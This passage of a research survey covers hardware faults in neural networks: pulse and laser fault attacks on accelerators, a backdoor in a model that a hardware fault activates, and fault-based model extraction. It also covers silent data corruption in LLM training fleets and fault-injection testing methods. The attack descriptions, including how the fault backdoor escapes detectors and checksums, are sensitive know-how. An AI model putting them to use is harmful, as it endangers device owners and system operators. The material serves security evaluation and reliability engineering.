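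The explanation for why the integer models resisted faults is also incomplete. Many damaged bytes came back as 11111111 or 11111110. According to the paper, these bytes set an integer weight to its maximum, but in the signed encoding it uses, they represent −1 and −2, which are close to zero. The 8-bit models may therefore have resisted the faults partly because of how this particular chip fails, and a chip whose faults mostly changed the top bit could harm them more.

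### Pulses on a commercial accelerator

In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) attacked a USB accelerator that runs image models outside data centres. They removed its case and loaded ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or VGG-11. In each trial, they fired a single pulse and then measured the model's accuracy on 512 images.

At one sensitive spot on the chip, 18% to 31% of pulses cut accuracy from more than 70% to less than 5%, depending on the model and the timing. After these pulses, the stick kept returning answers without reporting an error, and the damage lasted until the researchers reloaded the model. Another 12% to 40% of pulses made the stick hang or report an error, which a simple timer can detect. In 12 of the 22 accuracy collapses that the researchers traced, the model gave every image the same label.

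Pulses fired while the stick was idle, a second before it started work, caused collapses at similar rates. Checking the weights at loading time would therefore miss the damage. The researchers could not tell whether a pulse had changed the weights, the program or the chip's settings.

Finding the sensitive spots took about 16,000 trials. When the researchers instead fired at 2,750 random positions around the idle chip, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. They had only one stick, so an attacker who practises on one unit might have to search again on the next. The coil also had to be within about half a millimetre of the chip's package, so an attacker could not do this just by standing beside the device.

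### A laser aimed at stored weights

In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) used an infrared laser to change a neural network's weights as a microcontroller read them from flash memory. They milled away the chip's packaging and aimed the laser at the memory. When the chip reads a bit, it compares a small current with a reference level. The laser adds to that current, so a 0 reads as a 1, while a 1 stays the same.

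Setting the top bit of a positive 8-bit weight does the same damage as flipping it, but a negative weight does not change because its top bit is already 1. In a test on a very small network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements, setting five bits reduced accuracy from 96% to 30%, about the level of guessing.

One laser spot could reach only a quarter of the weights during a calculation, because the memory stores four weights per row and the spot affects a single column of bits. The researchers also knew all the weights and had added a signal to the program to time the laser pulses. They describe their work as a security evaluation, which normally assumes a very capable attacker.

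The laser leaves the stored weights intact, but a different laser attack changes the stored values. *Laser Fault Injection on power off devices* describes persistent faults in the flash memory of a microcontroller that was switched off. Built-in laser detectors don't work during this attack because they need power too. If the device reads its weights from the damaged flash, restarting it would not help, and the owner would have to write them again from a clean copy.

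### A fault that triggers a backdoor

Hommes and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by a hardware fault, rather than by a pattern in the input as in most backdoor attacks. The attack has one stage before the device goes into use and another on site.

Before deployment, the attacker experiments on an identical chip to find a fault that reliably changes one value to a known number. In one case, a pulse during a convolution set a single byte to 127 in a feature map, the grid of activations that a layer produces. The attacker then teaches the model to respond to that value. Hommes and colleagues did this by overwriting the activation in 10% of the training examples and relabelling them as "7". They also did it without any training data, by editing the weights of a finished model. The attacker then has to get the altered model into the product, for example as a dishonest supplier.

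On site, the attacker needs no password or network connection, only a way to cause the fault at the right moment. The fault makes the model output "7" for any image. Without the fault, the versions trained to respond to it still recognised about 99.4% of handwritten digits. The same fault did not affect an ordinary model's accuracy.

In the feature-map tests on digits, 13% to 20% of electromagnetic injection attempts caused the intended fault, compared with 5.8% for a model that classifies small colour photographs. Every successful fault triggered the backdoor. At a 13% success rate, an attacker should need about eight attempts on average, and the measured average was nine. Voltage glitches on another board caused the fault in at least 99.9% of attempts.

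Repeated attempts are easy in a laboratory, where the same image can stay in front of the model. But a car passes a stop sign only once, and a failed pulse may reset the chip. The researchers also added a signal to the program to mark when the target operation starts. A real attacker would have to infer the timing, for instance from the chip's power use, which Hommes and colleagues consider harder but feasible.

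All four backdoor detectors tested on the digit model found a comparison backdoor triggered by one pixel, but only one found the backdoor in the second layer's feature map. None found the second-layer version in the colour-photograph model. Most of these detectors look for a suspicious pattern in the input, which the second-layer backdoor doesn't use. A checksum helps only if someone edited the weights after the developer computed the checksum.

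### Why not just cut the power?

Someone who can hold a coil against a camera's chip could also cover the lens, cut the cable or steal the camera. *The Weight of a Bit* acknowledges that, for denial of service, removing the power source is simpler than injecting faults. Breier and Hou nevertheless conclude that fault attacks are practical in many situations, especially with physical access, because the injection devices often cost less than $1,000. They are more doubtful about lasers outside the laboratory, since opening a chip can destroy it. An attack may also take weeks of preparation, which equipment prices don't include.

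One reason to inject a fault rather than cut a cable is that a fault is harder to notice. The Neural Compute Stick kept returning labels after its accuracy had collapsed, although an operator would probably soon notice that almost all of them were wrong. The backdoor is harder to detect because it changes a single answer and leaves the input and the stored weights unchanged. Putting tape on a stop sign may still be cheaper, but it leaves evidence.

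An attacker who opens the device might also try to replace the whole model. Secure boot, which checks software before a device runs it, is meant to prevent this, but Breier and Hou cite glitches that bypassed it. For such an attacker, a glitch is most useful for getting past secure boot, since they then don't need to work out which weights to damage.

The objection also doesn't apply when attackers own the device, and they can buy many products and work on them at home for as long as they like. Liu, Wang and colleagues list successful glitching attacks on a smart meter, a Starlink terminal, the Nintendo Switch and hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. None of these attacks targeted a machine-learning model, but they show that people do glitch products.

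Stealing a proprietary model is the best reason to use faults, because the attacker can't get the model by destroying the device and needs only one success on one purchased unit. If a fault flips the sign of one product w·x in a sum, the sum changes by 2wx, so an attacker who knows x and can measure the change can calculate the weight w. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) used sign flips to recover a network's parameters exactly, but only in simulation.

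An attacker whose laser can only set bits to 1 can infer a bit's original value by checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the bit was 0, and if it never changes over many inputs, the bit was probably already 1. In *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used this kind of information to train a substitute model on only 8% of the training data, with nearly the same accuracy as the original. The method matters mainly for devices that prevent attackers from reading the weights directly.

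## Records from deployed systems

Large language models train on thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and some of those GPUs produce wrong results even without an attack. An error that the hardware does not report is called silent data corruption. Company records of such faults show how often they occur naturally, which anyone trying to detect a deliberate attack would need to know.

### How often hardware corrupts training

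ByteDance uses a system called AEGIS to check calculations during training. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that it detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused visible problems, such as a loss that became NaN, and in the other 15, training continued with wrong numbers.

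Thirteen of the incidents happened in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, probably because ByteDance removed faulty GPUs as AEGIS found them. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the rate on 10,000 GPUs fell from one incident every six days to one every 15 days. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the network that AEGIS did not cover.

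Meta counted six interruptions from silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). The run used 16,384 GPUs (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*), which comes to about 21 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout.

| Record | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident | On 10,000 GPUs |
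|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all detected incidents | 18 | 1.9 million | One every 8 days |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 3 | 11.7 million | One every 49 days |
| Meta, interruptions of Llama 3 training | 6 | 3.5 million | One every 15 days |

Meta counted only faults that stopped the training, which makes its rate look lower than ByteDance's. If only ByteDance's three visible failures are counted, Meta's rate was about three times as high. AEGIS may have removed some GPUs before they did visible harm, and chance could also explain much of the difference because the counts are only three and six. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Converting that into a rate per chip would require the number of chips.

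Another way to measure the problem is to count defective chips. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that traditionally worried engineers, such as those caused by cosmic rays. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a similar estimate for Google's data centres, around 1,000 chips per million. ByteDance's 13 GPUs fit these figures if roughly 10,000 GPUs did all the work, which would have taken about five months.

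The problem affects hardware from more than one manufacturer. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that silent data corruption was among the new causes of failure Meta had to deal with when it began training on AMD's MI350X GPUs as well as NVIDIA's.

These records are mostly about training. A defective GPU can also corrupt a finished model's answers. Meta warns that one such fault could affect thousands of users, but gives no count of such cases.

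### What is wrong with the defective GPUs

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centres. The two ByteDance studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

Engineers usually suspected the software first. In one case, they repeated a training run ten times from the same saved version of the model. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4. It jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps from before. A programming error would normally cause a failure at the same point each time. In another case, a GPU corrupted a count of how many tokens to send to each part of a model. The program later crashed at a correct line of code, with an error message about mismatched array sizes.

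A NaN does not prove that the hardware is faulty either. Wan and colleagues traced four NaN incidents in large training jobs over one month, three to the infrastructure and one to the user's code.

Many of the 23 GPUs worked properly at first. About a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, another quarter in the first two months and 40% after around a year. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance, so signals may arrive late or at the wrong level.

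The errors also depend on the data. One GPU multiplied matrices of 32-bit numbers incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, while two others were wrong across all the ranges tested. Zheng and colleagues also compared number formats on four GPUs:

| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 and FP16 | TF32 and INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
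| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

All four GPUs gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, the 16-bit formats that language-model training uses for most of its multiplications, so a test that only multiplied 16-bit matrices would have passed them. But these GPUs could still corrupt training through the other operations it needs. More than 80% of the 23 GPUs first showed an error in an operation other than plain matrix multiplication.

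Error registers, performance counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs, so the hardware's own monitoring did not help identify the defective ones. The number of errors ECC recorded was also unrelated to silent corruption, because ECC protects stored data and in most of the defective GPUs the errors occurred during calculation.

The two ByteDance studies differ on whether memory is ever the cause. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory in their cases because ECC protects it. But Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that saved an intermediate value in memory and read it back with one bit changed, without an ECC alarm. Ordinary ECC should repair a single flipped bit, so either it failed or the bit changed somewhere ECC does not cover.

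### Why factory-style tests miss so many

Manufacturers supply diagnostic programs that run demanding calculations and compare the results with known answers. Lei and colleagues, citing Wan and colleagues, give a detection rate of about 70% for such tests. Zheng and colleagues found that such tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. The manufacturer's tools detected 30%, a popular stress test called GPU-Burn detected 20%, and a method that searches for inputs likely to reveal errors detected 37.5%.

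Lei and colleagues' own result is closer to the lower figures. Their diagnostic test found only two of eight faulty machines, while AEGIS found all eight. If the test's true detection rate were 70%, it would find two or fewer of eight only about 1% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result.

They suggest that the difference comes from earlier screening. Suppose a test finds 70 of 100 faulty GPUs, and the other 30 go into service. If the test had a 70% chance of catching any faulty GPU, running it again would find about 21 of the 30. If it cannot detect certain kinds of fault, it will miss most of the 30 however often it runs. The eight machines had passed strict tests before they entered service, so their faults were the kind that such tests miss.

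Ageing may also contribute, because a GPU that passes its tests today can develop a fault next month. Some faults are intermittent. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every test immediately after a restart, but the fault returned a month later.

A test can also fail to reproduce the data that triggers the error. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly ran the workload that had raised the alarm on each defective GPU. Some GPUs produced an error every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines that caused one fault.

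Meta regularly tests its machines. Full checks take 45 to 60 days to cover all of them, while shorter tests that run alongside normal work take days. Meta also uses a method called Hardware Sentinel, which looks for suspicious patterns of software errors, and reports that it does 41% better than testing. When Zheng and colleagues tried the method on ByteDance's GPUs, it found 17.5% of the defective ones. Errors usually appeared in the logs only after they had done damage.

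### Checking a multiplication with a checksum

Matrix multiplication takes up much of the time in training a language model, and there is a cheap way to check it. Let A and B be matrices, and let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side multiplies the matrices and then adds up each row of the result. The right side adds up each row of B first and then multiplies A by those sums. The two results must be equal, but the right side takes far less computation.

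Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of B add up to 11 and 15.

| | AB, first column | AB, second column | Sum of the row | A(B**1**) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 | 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 | 41 | 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 |
| Second row | 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 | 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 | 93 | 3×11 + 4×15 = 93 |

Suppose a fault flips one bit of the 22, changing it from 10110 in binary to 11110, which is 30. The first row then adds up to 49 instead of 41, so the error must be in that row. The second column's sum is also wrong by 8, so the error is where that row and column meet.

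Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion individual products, while computing A(B**1**) takes only 17 million. The check misses errors in the same row that cancel out, for example if one number is 8 too high and another 8 too low. It also misses errors that were in A or B before the calculation began, because both sides use the same wrong numbers and still agree.

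### Why rounding causes false alarms

In exact arithmetic, the two sides are always equal on healthy hardware. But computers round their results, and BF16 rounds heavily because it has only seven mantissa bits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers, so rounding can change each result by up to 1. In a row of 4,096 such numbers, the rounding errors partly cancel but typically still add up to about 37. A fault that changed one number by 8 would be indistinguishable from this rounding error. If engineers set the alarm threshold low enough to catch it, healthy GPUs would trigger the alarm constantly.

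Lei and colleagues avoid most of this error by adding up the rows for AEGIS's checksum before the results are rounded to BF16. NVIDIA's GPUs and similar chips multiply BF16 numbers but keep the running totals in FP32 and round only at the end. Near 300, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart, compared with 2 for BF16.

To test the idea, the researchers injected errors as large as the usual difference between the two FP32 checksums. The FP32 check detected 98% of them, and the BF16 check detected none. The BF16 check reached a similar rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. In actual use, it never located a faulty GPU.

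Some rounding differences remain, and their size changes during training, so AEGIS adjusts its alarm threshold. It raises the threshold after a suspicious result, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a quiet period. This prevents large numbers of false alarms, but a second, smaller error soon after the first could go undetected.

Lei and colleagues found another check for attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. These shares add up to 1 for each token, so two arrays in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, must have the same column sums. A mismatch can reveal an error in any of several earlier steps, so AEGIS does not have to check each one.

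### Confirming a fault by replay

A checksum mismatch suggests a fault but does not prove one, so AEGIS saves the suspicious row and the numbers needed to recalculate it, then repeats the calculation when a GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. If the two results differ by even one bit, AEGIS reports a fault. Repeating the calculation confirms faults well because most of them are erratic. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The GPU usually gave the correct answer, about −8.6 × 10^20, but occasionally gave a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

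A replay on the same GPU will not detect a fault that always gives the same wrong answer. Every fault that Lei and colleagues observed was erratic, perhaps partly because their method is better at detecting erratic faults.

Training also repeats some calculations anyway, because it often discards activations after the forward pass to save memory and recalculates them to compute the gradients. AEGIS reduces the original and recalculated activations to short fingerprints, which record whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even. The fingerprints must match exactly, so rounding causes no false alarms. A single flip always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out. This comparison detected 12 of the 18 incidents.

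Running all the checks slowed training by 2.35% on average. ByteDance applied the checksums to only a sample of the multiplications, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86% but made faults more likely to go undetected. AEGIS also issued 21 warnings about unusual results that it could not confirm. Eleven came from GPUs that later proved faulty. Another six came from a single GPU over one month, but no offline test could reproduce its errors.

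Replay requires healthy GPUs to produce identical results, but they do not always do so, because the order of additions affects rounding. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. When thousands of GPUs combine their results in a slightly different order, the answer can therefore change without any fault. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order of these operations during both normal training and replay. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut the time engineers spent debugging by 70%.

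Their own system, SDCHunter, starts when something looks wrong. It divides the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and compares fingerprints of the results passed between groups of GPUs to find the group whose results differ. Training resumes without that group, usually within an hour, while the system repeats the faulty step and compares every intermediate result to identify the defective GPU. Checking in that much detail all the time would be too slow, since fingerprinting after every operation made the program almost eight times as slow. The fingerprinting also lowered the error rate of two defective GPUs, because the extra work changed the timing that triggered their faults.

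SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by mid-2026. Its reported detection rate of 100% on real cases may refer largely to GPUs that it had itself identified, so the rate is less informative than it seems. SDCHunter detected 91% of injected faults, on average three training steps after the fault. Monitoring the loss detected 16%, after an average of 127 steps.

### Which faults fade and which persist

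A company that finds a faulty GPU has to decide whether the model being trained on it is still usable. Fleet records don't show how the fault changed the model, because companies don't train a large model again without the fault for comparison. To study these effects, researchers have injected faults into smaller models or trained models on hardware known to be faulty.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications on one GPU. In their first tests, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, sometimes made the loss jump, but the loss returned to normal immediately. Errors in the backward pass did more lasting damage because they directly corrupted the gradients used to update the weights. The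 overall size of the gradient, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10^19.

Training programs usually scale down very large gradients, a safeguard called gradient clipping. Clipping limits the size of the change to the weights but does not correct its direction. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a fault changes the second number to 10^10. Clipping the result to length 1 gives approximately (0.00000000006, 1), so that step changes the second weight but barely changes the first. Altenbernd and colleagues found that recalculating the latest step after detecting such an error largely repaired the damage.

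Some errors in the forward pass persist, however. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared faults in different parts of two small language models. In attention, numbers called queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and numbers called values carry the information. Faults in the values caused large jumps in the loss that later faded, while faults in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left the largest difference at the end of training. Attention turns queries and keys into shares that always add up to 1, so even badly wrong ones produce normal-looking numbers, and the model learns from information taken from the wrong tokens.

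The two studies disagree partly because they measured differently. Xia and colleagues counted a final difference as meaningful if it exceeded the largest difference between fault-free runs, which was about 0.0005 in one model. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiment, the fault-free loss varied by about 0.006 between starting points, so they could have missed effects of that size. Xia and colleagues also corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of training steps. Their results show which parts of a model are most sensitive, but a real fault may have a much smaller effect.

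A permanent defect can cause errors repeatedly. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded the resulting errors. They then reproduced these error patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. In 57% to 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, the final perplexity was within 1% of normal.

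Faults in 1% of training steps or fewer did not measurably change the final perplexity, but damage appeared at 5% and above. With a fault at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, close to the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs reached at least 192. Faults early in training did more harm than later ones.

In every run with a permanent fault, the weights moved steadily further from those of the fault-free model, even when the loss was normal. At the lowest fault rates, the distance stayed close to zero. Some models whose perplexity had returned to normal did worse on language tests. Perplexity is an average over a great deal of text, so it can stay normal even when a model has lost particular abilities.

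Tyagi and colleagues rank number formats by how much the final perplexity varied. FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, was the most resilient, followed by BF16 and FP16. For the smaller model, however, 42% of FP8 runs crashed, compared with 17% of FP16 runs. Only 0.5% of FP8 runs finished with a changed perplexity, compared with 11% of FP16 runs. A company that worries most about undetected damage might prefer FP8, since a crash reveals that something is wrong.

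In these runs, errors in the weight gradients did little harm, which seems to contradict Altenbernd and colleagues. Averaging may explain the difference, because Tyagi and colleagues averaged gradients across 16 GPUs. If one GPU's gradient is wrong by 1.6, the average is wrong by only 0.1. Averaging offers less protection against extreme errors, since an error of 10^10 still shifts the average by more than 600 million. A NaN from one GPU makes the average NaN, so a single GPU can spoil an update for thousands of others.

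Ma and colleagues used real faulty hardware instead of injecting errors. They trained a model on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, pairing each with a healthy machine doing the same work. Three of the 15 made no errors in the first experiment. At a single step, the error in the gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's size. During longer training, the loss stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. When the researchers trained existing models further, some machines caused sudden jumps in the loss, and in a few cases the weights were completely ruined.

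### Interference with satellite navigation

The clearest cases of deliberate interference outside laboratories involve satellite navigation. In March 2025, the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly asked governments to protect satellite navigation from jamming and spoofing. In June, the airline association IATA and the European Union's aviation safety agency reported that aircraft lost GPS signals 220% more often in 2024 than in 2021.

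The IATA figure counts lost signals, so it is better evidence of jamming than of spoofing. Neither needs a learned model to work, since the receiver uses fixed equations and a ship's autopilot or an aircraft's navigation system can follow a false position without one. Drones and self-driving cars may also pass the position to learned models, but an incident can be counted as an attack on a machine-learning system only if its report describes that software.

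### Would anyone notice an attack?

The evidence covered here includes no confirmed malicious bit flip or LiDAR attack on a deployed machine-learning system. None of the data-centre records above attributes a fault to an attacker. The ByteDance studies trace their confirmed faults to defective GPUs and one false alarm to a software bug. The bit-flip and LiDAR attacks in the earlier sections were all experiments by researchers.

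ByteDance's records are a poor place to look for such attacks. They cover the company's own training jobs, not rented GPUs that several customers share, where a Rowhammer attack would be easier. The faults that AEGIS confirmed also recurred on the same GPUs, as expected from worn hardware. Faults from an attack would be more likely to appear on whichever machines ran the attacker's program.

Checks designed for defective chips could also miss an attack on stored weights. Both sides of a checksum comparison would use the altered weights, so they would agree. Recalculated activations would also match because they would use the same weights. Reloading the model, a natural response when it malfunctions, would replace the altered weights and erase the evidence.

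An engineer who found the flipped bit might still not know what caused it. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software error before they considered the hardware. Once they had found a faulty GPU, they would have little reason to suspect another customer's program. To recognise an attack, they would need to know which programs had shared the machine and what those programs were doing in memory at the time.

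A LiDAR attack on a car could be equally hard to recognise. The laser light is usually invisible to people, and the attacker can leave with the equipment. If the car stops for an obstacle that isn't there, its owner may blame the software. An investigator would need the raw sensor data from before and during the stop, since a list of detected objects would show only that the car had detected an obstacle. A mirror attack would be even harder to identify from LiDAR data alone, because the mirror reflects the car's own pulses.

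## Testing a model by injecting faults

Engineers who put a model into a car or a satellite need to know how often a random hardware fault would make it give a wrong answer. Natural faults are too rare to wait for. ByteDance, for example, recorded one incident of silent data corruption per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Engineers therefore run fault-injection campaigns, often with thousands of faults.

### The steps of a campaign

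A campaign starts with a fault model. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) assume that faults hit each weight or activation independently with the same small probability, and flip exactly one bit of each value they hit. They also assume that the faults are natural and temporary, and explicitly exclude attackers. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, a network with 10 million weights would have about 100 flipped bits in each trial. Many other campaigns inject a single fault per trial, which makes it easier to trace an effect to its cause.

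The engineer then runs the model without a fault and saves the output for comparison. This works only if the fault-free model gives the same output every time, but a chatbot normally picks each token partly at random. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) presents a tool called LLMFI that always picks the most probable token, so that any difference in output can be attributed to the injected fault.

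The engineer then injects the fault. LLMFI does this in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework that lets a program insert extra code before or after any part of a model. LLMFI imitates a memory fault by changing a weight just before the model uses it, and a calculation fault by changing an activation just after the model computes it. The engineer can also choose when the fault occurs. Huang and colleagues found that models were more vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token than later in the answer. A fault during reading can corrupt the stored context that the model uses to produce every later token, and a wrong first token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

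The engineer then compares the two outputs. Suppose the fault-free answer to a sum is "The total is 12."

| Outcome | Output after the fault |
|---|---|
| No effect | "The total is 12." |
| Tolerable change | "The sum is 12." |
| Wrong answer | "The total is 72." |
| Crash | An error message, or nothing |

How engineers classify these outcomes can greatly change the measured failure rate. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any changed token as silent data corruption. If the correct output were "The total is 12", both "The sum is 12" and "The total is 72" would count as corrupted. Checking only the number would give a lower failure rate for the same model.

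After many repetitions, the engineer divides the number of failures by the number of trials. This gives the chance that a fault causes a failure, but not how often faults occur. If a chip has 1,000 faults per billion hours and 2% of them cause a wrong answer, it will give 20 wrong answers per billion hours. The 2% comes from the injection tests, but the 1,000 has to come from field records or radiation tests.

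### Software, instructions, circuits and beams

LLMFI uses software to inject faults by changing the numbers in a model. Engineers can also inject them closer to the hardware, which is more realistic but usually slower or more expensive.

| Level | What changes | Realism | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Weights and activations | Lowest | Close to normal | An ordinary computer |
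| Instruction | Values that a real chip's instructions use | Medium | Slower, but practical for language models | The chip itself |
| Hardware description | Storage cells and logic in a simulated chip | High, if the design matches the real chip | Often orders of magnitude slower than the chip | The chip's design and a lot of computing time |
| Particle beam | Whatever the particles hit in a real chip | Highest | Normal, but beam time is limited | A specialised facility |

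Researchers often use a tool called NVBitFI to inject instruction-level faults on NVIDIA GPUs. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) explains that the tool inspects each instruction in a program and, if one matches the engineer's specification, inserts a small function right after it that corrupts the result. To imitate a permanent defect, the tool repeats the error throughout the program.

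Some instructions handle memory addresses or loop counters rather than weights or activations, and corrupting an address or counter can crash the program. Software injection misses some of these failures. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), which concerns a network for the Belle II particle physics experiment, cites a study in which stalls, timeouts and early terminations were more common than losses of accuracy.

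A fault in a shared circuit can also corrupt many values at once. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and one fault in the circuit that schedules them can affect every thread in a warp. UBC's *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults* describes how a bit stuck at one value corrupted several output channels of a convolution. Flipping one bit in one activation would not reproduce either effect.

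Simulating a chip's circuits is too slow for testing a large language model, and manufacturers rarely publish the designs of their latest GPUs. Researchers therefore combine detailed fault simulation with faster injection in software. In *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022) first injected faults at a detailed level to learn what errors they cause, then reproduced those error patterns in fast software simulations. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) took error patterns from a simulated NVIDIA-style GPU, injected them into neural networks with NVBitFI, and compared the results with tests in a neutron beam.

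A beam test is the best check on the other methods because nobody has to guess what a fault looks like. It also measures how often particles cause faults, which the other methods cannot do. Its main drawback is that the engineer cannot choose which circuit a particle hits and often cannot find out afterwards, so a beam is a poor way to find which part of a model needs protection.

### Tools and their upkeep

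Several research groups have published their software tools, but some of these have had no updates for years.

| Tool | What it alters | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFI | Results of operations in TensorFlow programs | May 2021 |
| TensorFI 2 | Weights or layer outputs in TensorFlow 2 programs | March 2022 |
| PyTorchFI | Weights or activations in PyTorch models | Package 2021, code July 2024 |
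| LLTFI | Values in a model's compiled code | No clear date |
| LLMFI | Weights or activations in language models | New in 2026 |

The two TensorFI tools appear to be inactive, judging by the dates on Good First Issue's *DependableSystemsLab/TensorFI* and *DependableSystemsLab/TensorFI2* pages. One user published a separate copy of TensorFI 2 with new features that the maintainers had not yet merged. Users can add *PyTorchFI* to a program with as few as three lines of code. As of February 2025, its developers had last changed the code in July 2024 and had 15 open issues, according to ecosyste.ms' *PyTorchFI* page. The version that most people would install dates from November 2021, according to DepScope's *pytorchfi* page.

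LLTFI translates a TensorFlow or PyTorch model into LLVM code, an intermediate form that compilers produce before machine code, and injects faults there. Because this code includes address calculations and loops, LLTFI can imitate more kinds of failure than a tool that changes only weights and activations. It is unclear how current LLTFI is, since DependableSystemsLab's *LLTFI* page requires LLVM 15, a compiler version from 2022. It may still work well for an old image classifier, but it may not support newer models or number formats.

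Testing large language models also requires faster tools. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) presents LLMEI, which marks all the bits to flip in an array, then flips them in one operation. PyTorch cannot do this directly with floating-point numbers, so LLMEI treats their bits as integers. This made the injection step more than 1,000 times as fast, but the model still takes as long as usual to answer.

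Running the model then takes most of the time. In one test, LLMFI took about 0.9 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 without injection. At that rate, testing ten thousand faults with one prompt each would take about two and a half hours, but testing each fault on 1,000 prompts would take more than 100 days.

### How many faults to inject

Even a small model has too many possible faults to test them all routinely. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues tested them all in two image classifiers to check their sampling methods (*Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, 2023). ResNet-20 has only 268,346 weights, but testing it took 17 million injections and about 37 days. MobileNetV2 took 141 million injections and 54 days.

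Engineers normally test a random sample instead. They calculate its size with a formula that *Statistical Fault Injection* introduced for circuits in 2009:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

- n is the number of faults to inject.
- N is the number of possible faults.
- e is the margin of error, so 0.01 means one percentage point either way.
- t depends on the confidence level, and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%.
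- p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Engineers who have no estimate use 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

For a 1% margin at 95% confidence, t² p(1 − p) is 1.96² × 0.25 = 0.9604. Dividing this by e², or 0.0001, gives 9,604, and the formula becomes

n = N / (1 + (N − 1) / 9,604)

For the 17 million faults of ResNet-20, n is 9,599. For the 224 billion bits of a model with 14 billion 16-bit weights, n is 9,604. The size of the model hardly affects n, for the same reason that an opinion poll needs about as many people in a large country as in a small one.

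If temporary faults can occur at any moment, N also has to include every moment. According to *Whose Fault Is It*, chip engineers handle this for ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, by picking random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle.

A margin of one percentage point is of little use when failures are rare. In ResNet-20, 1.16% of all faults led to wrong predictions, so a sample with that margin could give an estimate from 0.2% to 2.1%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points with p = 0.5 would require about 1.5 million injections at 99% confidence.

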